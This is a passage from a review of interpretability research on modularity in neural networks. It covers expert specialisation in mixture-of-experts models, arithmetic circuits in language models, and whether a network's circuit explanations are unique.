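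### Learned routing and ideal routing

In these experiments, nobody knew what the best possible routing would be. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, used artificial tasks for which they did know. In the simplest, the network receives two numbers and a label c for the rule to apply, and must output

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

There were between 2 and 32 rules and always as many modules as rules, so each module could learn one. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models in all, of four kinds:

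- a single network without modules
- a modular network that used the whole input to decide how much each module contributed
- a modular network that used only the rule label to decide
- a modular network with ideal routing, which the researchers set up to send each rule to its own module.

Ideal routing gave the best results in most comparisons, especially when there were many rules. It also helped on new kinds of input, such as numbers with a larger spread or sequences of a different length. The modular networks that learned their own routing usually outperformed the single network, but often only slightly.

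To measure collapse, Mittal and colleagues compared the least-used module with its fair share:

collapse = 1 − R × (share of the least-used module)

where R is the number of modules. If the least-used of four modules has a 5% share, collapse is 0.8. It rose with the number of rules in both kinds of network with learned routing. Even a router that saw only the rule label, and so needed only to match labels to modules, often failed to find a one-to-one match.

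This supports the claim that good gates help networks generalise, but the researchers supplied the most helpful gates. The networks that learned their own routing could have represented the same solution, but training didn't find it. Mittal and colleagues suggest that a balancing term might have helped. Their routers blended the outputs of all the modules instead of choosing a few, so the results may not apply directly to language models.

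### Tokens, subjects or small jobs?

Specialisation is harder to measure in real text. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) notes that experts in earlier work learned to match well-defined clusters in synthetic data, but that it is unclear whether this applies to language. Studies of language models have disagreed. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) says that the developers of the open model OLMoE reported experts that specialised in broad subjects, while work on OpenMoE and Mixtral found that routing depended mainly on individual tokens or syntax. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) found groups of two to five experts that received up to 70.5% of the routing weight, whatever the subject.

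Wang and colleagues trained a standard model with 128 experts per layer and grouped tokens by their routing. The groups matched categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Text on most pairs of subjects used similar experts, and the tokens of one document were scattered across many groups. Training apparently balanced the experts over many documents at once, so balancing over too few documents can't be the only reason that experts fail to match subjects.

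An expert for prepositions would be useful in texts on any subject, so routing by syntax fits the reuse claim better than routing by subject. But this routing only shows that similar tokens go to the same expert, which might still process them differently in a poem and in a contract.

Herbst and colleagues studied what experts contribute to the output by giving a language model the 20 texts in which an expert had the largest effect and asking it to describe the expert's job. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes chemical and biological terms. A second language model used each description to decide which new texts the expert was active in. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in small jobs that may be confined to one subject.

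Herbst and colleagues also wrote sentences to test the descriptions. For example, an expert that completes idioms should promote "room" after "the elephant in the". On such sentences, the expert was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out about 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about what the experts do. However, they measured each expert's contribution without removing the expert, so other experts might be able to do the same job. Descriptions based on an expert's 20 strongest examples may also miss much of what it does the rest of the time.

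Lasy and colleagues found much more variety within each expert. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert, and sorted the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. The average would be 1 if each expert covered a single cluster, and about 16.6 if features were assigned at random. An expert seems to handle many unrelated things, though its features are more alike than chance would produce. Because the clusters are narrow, a broad subject such as medicine could cover several, so the result is weaker evidence against broad specialisation than the gap between 11 and 1 suggests.

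Lasy and colleagues propose that unrelated computations can share an expert because they are rarely needed at once, which is also why features can share neurons in superposition. If so, a single expert may contain several circuits, and after the router chooses the expert, gates inside it would still have to determine which circuit runs.

### Neurons across experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, explain part of the disagreement by looking at individual neurons. They measured a neuron's importance to a subject as

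√( Σₜ (p(t) a(t))² ) × ‖w‖

where p(t) is the weight that the router gives the neuron's expert at token t, a(t) is the neuron's activation, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector it writes. For each of several kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine and code, they selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

In six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, while different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give about 6%. The router explains some of this overlap, because a neuron can matter only when its expert runs. But when Zhou and colleagues chose neurons at random, keeping the number selected in each expert the same, the expected overlap within a subject was 22 to 40 percentage points lower than the actual overlap. The samples therefore shared particular neurons as well as experts.

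The neurons for a subject were concentrated in some experts but not confined to them. Between 13% and 23% of experts held more than their expected share of the neurons selected for only one subject, and together these experts held 66% to 83% of those neurons. The same experts also contained neurons for other subjects. This can explain why some researchers find that routing varies with the subject while others find no clear boundaries between experts.

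The format of the task also affected which neurons were selected. Multiple-choice questions and ordinary text in the same category shared only about 35% of their selected neurons, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. If a model reused one set of neurons for every medical task, we would expect more overlap. But a neuron's importance doesn't show what it computes, and much of the difference may come from handling the format.

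### Making experts follow subjects

According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), we shouldn't expect routing to match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it. Most documents are about one subject, so Wang and colleagues made all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts, without giving the model any subject labels. During training, the router averages its probabilities over the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. It then selects each token's eight experts from this pool. The researchers picked d at random for each document so that the model would work with pools of different sizes.

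Their model had 14 billion parameters, of which it used about 1 billion for each token, and trained on a trillion tokens. Its routing groups matched subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics. To test whether the experts for a subject could work without the others, Wang and colleagues kept only those that the router used most on a few examples and removed the rest. They measured the drop in accuracy on school and university exam questions:

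| Experts kept | Standard model | Model with document pools |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 10 points | about 1 point |
| 12.5% | about 15 points | about 3 points |

The drops in the standard model are large, because the full model scored only 42.4% on the main test, 17.4 points above the 25% expected from guessing. A more sophisticated way of choosing which experts to keep didn't solve the problem.

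This is strong evidence that training can make parts of a language model separable by subject. However, the full model scored slightly lower than the standard model on four of five sets of tests, including 12.0% compared with 13.9% on mathematics problems, and slightly higher on the fifth. Wang and colleagues describe the two models' performance as matching. If separable modules were the main reason language models generalise, we might expect a clearer benefit.

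The constraint could also reduce reuse. If different subjects use different experts, each pool may have to learn its own way of handling prepositions, although the one shared expert could do some of this work. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the model duplicates such operations.

### Turning an ordinary model into experts

Researchers can also look for experts in dense models, which have ordinary MLP blocks and no router. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) started from the observation that few neurons are active at once. In a 700-million-parameter version of Google's T5 model, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the MLP neurons.

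They divided each MLP block into groups of 32 neurons. In the most successful version, they counted how often each pair of neurons was active together and put strongly linked neurons in the same group. They then trained a small network to predict how active each group would be on a given input, and ran only the groups with the highest predicted activity. Models of various sizes kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of their MLP weights.

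To see how much the grouping matters, we can compare it with random groups. These are the results for the 700-million-parameter model when it used 20% of its neurons:

| Groups | Choice of groups | Sentiment | Inference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| Random | By actual activity | 95.9% | 87.3% | 80.0% |
| Active together | By actual activity | 96.3% | 89.1% | 80.8% |
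| Random | By trained router | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Active together | By trained router | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |

Random groups of neurons do almost as well when groups are chosen by their actual activity. Most of the savings therefore come from how few neurons are active, and would be possible even if the neurons had no natural groups. Grouping neurons that are active together makes it easier to predict which groups an input will activate, so there is some structure, although the researchers added the router themselves.

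In a smaller T5 model that used 20% of its groups at a time, the router chose some groups for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%. Inputs to the rarely chosen groups were much more alike than inputs to the frequently chosen ones. A few general groups and many narrow ones would fit the library hypothesis, but they would also fit a collection of narrow rules with some shared processing. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Huang and Fu, 2023) showed that a dense model can also be fine-tuned as a mixture of experts built from its own neurons, without adding parameters.

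### Removing groups of neurons

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a later study with the same first author, tested whether such groups have particular functions. It measured how well each neuron's activity predicted the answers to 576 yes-or-no problems covering word meanings, facts, and tasks such as judging sentiment. It then checked whether the neurons that best predicted the answers to each type of problem were concentrated in certain groups.

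In T5, 12.0% of groups contained more task neurons than chance would explain, compared with 0.7% of random groups. For facts, the figures were 21.4% and 6.1%. The difference was smaller for word meanings (33.8% and 25.2%). Neurons that are active together therefore tend to be informative about the same things, particularly tasks.

To test whether the model depends on these groups, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the ones that best predicted the answers to several tasks. Disrupting 10% of the groups in the last four layers, or about 3% of all groups, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 points, to about the level of guessing. With enough noise, disrupting the neurons in these groups did more harm than disrupting the same number of individually predictive neurons, so the neurons in a group probably work together.

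But accuracy also fell on tasks that the researchers hadn't used to choose the groups. So the groups are important but not specific to one task, like many of the components that language models share across tasks.

The results were much weaker in Switch Transformer, which has a built-in router that chooses one expert per layer. Zhang and colleagues restricted the router in the last four layers and then fine-tuned the model. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 73.2% for the original model, 74.5% when the router could use only the experts that specialised in the task, and 72.8% when it could use only experts that didn't. The specialised experts helped, but others could largely replace them after fine-tuning.

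Specialised groups appeared early in training. The ranking of experts by function became fairly stable after about 15% of training, while the ranking of neurons took about 75%. Zhou and colleagues also found that neurons in newer mixture-of-experts models kept changing in importance after the ranking of experts had largely settled. Routing may therefore stabilise well before the computation inside each expert does. If so, an expert's function could develop to suit the tokens it happens to receive, rather than the router learning to send tokens to experts already suited to them.

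A built-in router is the clearest kind of gate, yet the experts it selects often handle parts of several jobs, and the neurons for one job may be spread across several experts. Finding a gate in a dense model is therefore only weak evidence that it controls a meaningful module. Mixture-of-experts models would be good for testing whether circuits are reused, because researchers can easily stop the router from choosing an expert. For example, they could block the expert that closes brackets in LaTeX and see whether the model also fails to close them in computer code. If it fails only in LaTeX, the model probably has separate circuits for the same job.

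## What evidence favours many narrow rules or tangled computation?

The best evidence for narrow rules comes from arithmetic, where researchers found neurons that each support a particular range or pattern of answers. Small networks that each draw a single picture are the most striking case of tangled computation. Neither rules out shared parts. Other experiments suggest that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts.

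### Arithmetic with many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open models do arithmetic: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They used short problems, such as "226 − 68 =", that covered all four basic operations, and every number was a single token.

Activation patching pointed to a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLP blocks in the middle and late layers then produce the answer there. In Llama 3 8B, this circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance when everything else was held at its average value. The circuit needed only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP blocks.

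Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. For example, if one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers below 165, only 158 gets support from all three.

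Nikankin and colleagues compared the problems that activated each neuron most with the problems that a given rule should cover. They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, though a match required only that the two sets of problems overlap by more than 60%. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems its rule covered by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and had a smaller effect on other problems. Removing the neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with other rules.

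If the model used a single general adder, damage to it should instead affect addition whatever the numbers are. The rules need no separate gate, because each neuron responds when its own pattern is present and the model adds up the results. They are also too general to count as memorisation, since a rule about even numbers applies to half of all problems. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. The rest also mattered to at least one other operation, though not necessarily for the same reason.

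The rules do not seem to be a temporary stage of training. Nikankin and colleagues followed them in Pythia from step 23,000, the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of rules formed gradually, and the model depended on such rules throughout. Unlike the small networks that grokked modular addition, Pythia showed no sign of replacing its rules with something more general.

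### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They argue that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B add by rotation, much like the small transformer that learned addition modulo 113.

According to their account, a model represents a number a with nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

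The first value grows steadily with the number. Each pair of cosine and sine values places the number on a circle, and counting up by T goes round the circle once. A line and a circle together make a helix. To add 36 and 59, start with the circle for T = 10, where 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Their sum is 1.5 turns, which is halfway round the circle, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle for T = 100, the sum is at 0.95 of a turn, which suggests 95. As in modular addition, the model needs several circles to tell the right answer from close neighbours, here 94 and 96.

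To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the model's internal state for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Inserting only the part described by the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition. It worked nearly as well for subtracting 23, but for multiplying by 1.5 it did worse than a general-purpose summary of the model's state with the same number of dimensions.

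In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLP blocks combine the two helices. They acknowledge that rotation could be one of several methods a model uses together. They also found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B.

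The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be using the circle with T = 2 as input, and one that responds to numbers ending in 6 could be using the circle with T = 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features like these, but consider them only part of the mechanism. If the neurons do use these circles, then many narrow rules take input from the same helix, much as many neurons in InceptionV1 take input from the same curve detectors. A model can also reuse a narrow rule, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with its feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

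The remaining disagreement is about whether one general operation turns a and b into a + b. If the model uses separate rules for each range, removing the neurons that matter most for sums between 60 and 70 should cause errors mostly within that range. If it adds by rotating helices, the same neurons should matter for sums of every size. Ablation results so far favour narrow rules, but many of those rules cover so many problems that the results don't settle the question. Models that read each digit as a separate token may also work differently.

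### A lookup table of shallow circuits

An informal proposal from 2026 extends the idea of narrow rules to everything a language model does. It compares the model to a huge lookup table whose entries are small circuits. The circuits are shallow, because the model runs through its layers only once per token. They share neurons in superposition, and one circuit's output can be another's input. Another shallow computation selects the circuits, using features of the problem that the model can work out in parallel.

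On this view, a model would still select and combine circuits, but with little deep reuse. It would have many specific circuits instead of a few general procedures for planning or search. The proposal is based on observations of how models behave, not on experiments inside them. For example, models often tried one strategy after another without using the details of a failed attempt to form a better plan. But a model with general circuits might do the same if it were bad at selecting them.

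One objection concerns capacity. The author guessed that a trillion-parameter model holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits. That ceiling would allow a thousand circuits per weight, and a critic replied that the circuits have to fit into the weights. Under the weight budget of the corrected construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a circuit 16 neurons wide with three layers of weights needs at least about 768 weights, so a trillion weights could hold at most about 1.3 billion such circuits. That is still an enormous table, but each circuit would have to cover far more cases than if there were a quadrillion.

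Other critics argued that a long chain of shallow circuits could carry out complex reasoning if each circuit's output helps determine which one runs next. The author thought that passing results through tokens would limit this, since a token carries only about ten bits. But attention also lets the model read its internal states at earlier positions, so a later layer can use an earlier decision that never appeared in the text.

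A shallow circuit can also be general. One participant said the proposal had to explain the helix, and another pointed out that the circuit for modular addition is also shallow, although it works for every pair of numbers. We therefore can't infer much about reuse from a circuit's depth, because reuse depends on how many inputs and tasks the circuit serves.

Another participant suggested that training might favour narrow circuits because gradient descent adjusts weights to improve performance on individual examples, whereas evolution selects traits for their benefits over a whole lifetime. But those adjustments add up across examples, and in the analysis by Saxe and colleagues, this cumulative effect favoured shared paths.

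*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes a purely behavioural version of the idea. It predicts that a language model succeeds at a task only if its training data contain similar enough tasks. A task's rarity should therefore predict success better for models than for people. Chess with slightly altered rules is the standard example, since it is rare but not much harder than ordinary chess.

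The library hypothesis also predicts trouble with rare tasks if they need a part that the model never learned. If the parts are familiar and only their combination is new, a model with a library should handle the task fairly easily, while one with a table of specific cases should not. To test this, researchers would need to vary the frequency of the parts and the frequency of their combinations independently.

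### Two networks that draw the same skull

Narrow rules are at least partly separable, since removing one does limited harm to problems it doesn't cover. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations, which would conflict with more of the library hypothesis than narrow rules do. A fractured network lacks reuse because it handles one concept with several redundant mechanisms. An entangled network lacks separability because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another.

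Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. The network receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Recording one neuron's activation at every pixel also produces a picture, which shows exactly what that neuron contributes.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of the next generation from 15 pictures at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks' weights and occasionally added neurons or connections. The site set no target, and one line of descent led from a symmetrical pattern to a face and eventually to a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers, gave it new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce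 the skull. The retrained network's picture looks the same as the original.

The evolved network and its trained copy produce the skull image in very different ways. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry seems to appear only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes to the copy distort the whole picture.

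Either kind of network can produce the same picture. Suppose a picture has eyes at x = −0.3 and x = 0.3. One network could compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and draw an eye wherever |x| is 0.3. Changing that 0.3 to 0.4 would move both eyes. Another network could draw each eye with its own weights, so changing the weights that set one eye's position would move only that eye.

Kumar and colleagues considered whether their method made the copy look disorganised, since a useful part might be a combination of neurons rather than a single one. They examined combinations of neurons and changed the weights in random directions, but the copy still looked disorganised. They found similar differences with two other pictures and with ReLU networks.

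This is good evidence that very different mechanisms can produce identical outputs, but it is weaker evidence about gradient descent. The evolved network started small and grew gradually, while human visitors chose pictures they liked, many of them symmetrical. When earlier researchers used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to match a fixed picture, the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. Aiming directly at a target may therefore matter more than using gradient descent.

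The experiment also does not test generalisation, because the copy trained on every pixel. Unlike the skull network, language models train on many related tasks. A shared part for addition could serve thousands of contexts in a language model, whereas a shared part for drawing eyes would serve only two eyes in the skull network. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might eventually learn symmetry once for all of them, but they did not test this.

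Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is mostly behavioural. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly counted a total of nine pencils, pens and erasers, but when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese, it answered "10". Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different mechanisms for the two problems. However, a model with one shared adder would make the same mistake if it failed to send the right numbers to the adder. GPT-2 Medium had a similar problem with coloured objects. It had suitable inhibition heads but didn't direct them properly. GPT-4 gets both counts right, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether it has a unified mechanism or just better coverage.

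A study of a transformer trained on Othello moves found that it kept track of the board with many rules for particular squares. One rule, for example, applied only when A4 had just been played and B4 and C4 were occupied. This is better evidence for narrow rules than for tangled computation. Newgas's network is a clearer case of tangled computation, since every neuron contributed to every output, but it is tiny.

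Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning could cause fractures. Language models encounter arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so they may develop separate arithmetic for calculus before their general arithmetic is good enough to use. This is plausible but speculative. At least some arithmetic isn't confined to one subject, as the addition feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses in journal citations shows.

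### Many circuits for one behaviour

The skull networks produce the same outputs but respond differently when researchers change their weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can match on everything we observe and still differ under intervention. Interventions should therefore help us choose between explanations. But Méloux, Portet and colleagues found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that, in small networks, many explanations can pass even strict tests.

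Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, researchers could interpret each of these circuits as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" describe different steps that always give the same answer.

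Counting circuits exaggerates the problem, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit creates another working circuit. A second test, by Méloux and colleagues, is harder to dismiss. They took two procedures for computing "exclusive or" and searched the network for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. To check a match, they patched in activations from another input and compared the new output with the procedure's prediction. They found 159 matches that passed every check, including some for both procedures.

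The problem worsened as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with procedures. Training on more functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four functions, with no clear change after that. This is somewhat encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks, but nobody can list every circuit in a model of that size.

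Méloux and colleagues also found the same problem in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. That network's last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show this.

These results are a particular problem for measuring reuse by overlap. Suppose either circuit A or circuit B can do one task, and either B or C can do another. A researcher who finds B both times will report complete overlap, while one who finds A and C may report none. Li and Subramani also found quite different circuits for the same task depending on which of two attribution methods they used. Interventions on the intact model are more informative. If changing one part affects both tasks in the way we expect, both tasks depend on it, even if we could also describe the network differently.

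These results, like the differences between runs of parameter decomposition, are compatible with separability but count against the idea that a network has one true set of parts. In these experiments, choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test that would also require a justification for leaving out the other parts. Bushnaq and colleagues used an adversary to apply a test of this kind, but the parts they found were still not unique.

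For many purposes, an explanation may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, a circuit that lets us predict and control a network's behaviour could be useful even if other circuits would also work.

### Testing the views on one model

Suppose a language model can add in plain sums, word problems and journal citations, and researchers remove the parts it uses for plain sums. The three views predict different results:

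| View | Addition in word problems and citations | Unrelated abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Library of circuits | Fails | Mostly survive |
| Narrow rules | Fails only where the same rules apply | Mostly survive |
| Fractured and entangled | Partly survives, through separate mechanisms | Some suffer unexpectedly |

Several sets of parts may explain how the model does plain sums, so the researchers would need to repeat the test, removing a different set each time. If the results depended heavily on which set they removed, the model might not fit any one row of the table.

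Different parts of one model could also fit different rows. In the arithmetic circuit Nikankin and colleagues found, a few general attention heads fetch the numbers, while many specialised neurons help produce the answer. Training most strongly favours sharing for common operations, such as copying a word. Kumar and colleagues expect fractures to do the most harm where training data are sparse. If both ideas are right, the same operation could be shared across common contexts and duplicated in rare ones, so a test using only common contexts would overestimate reuse.
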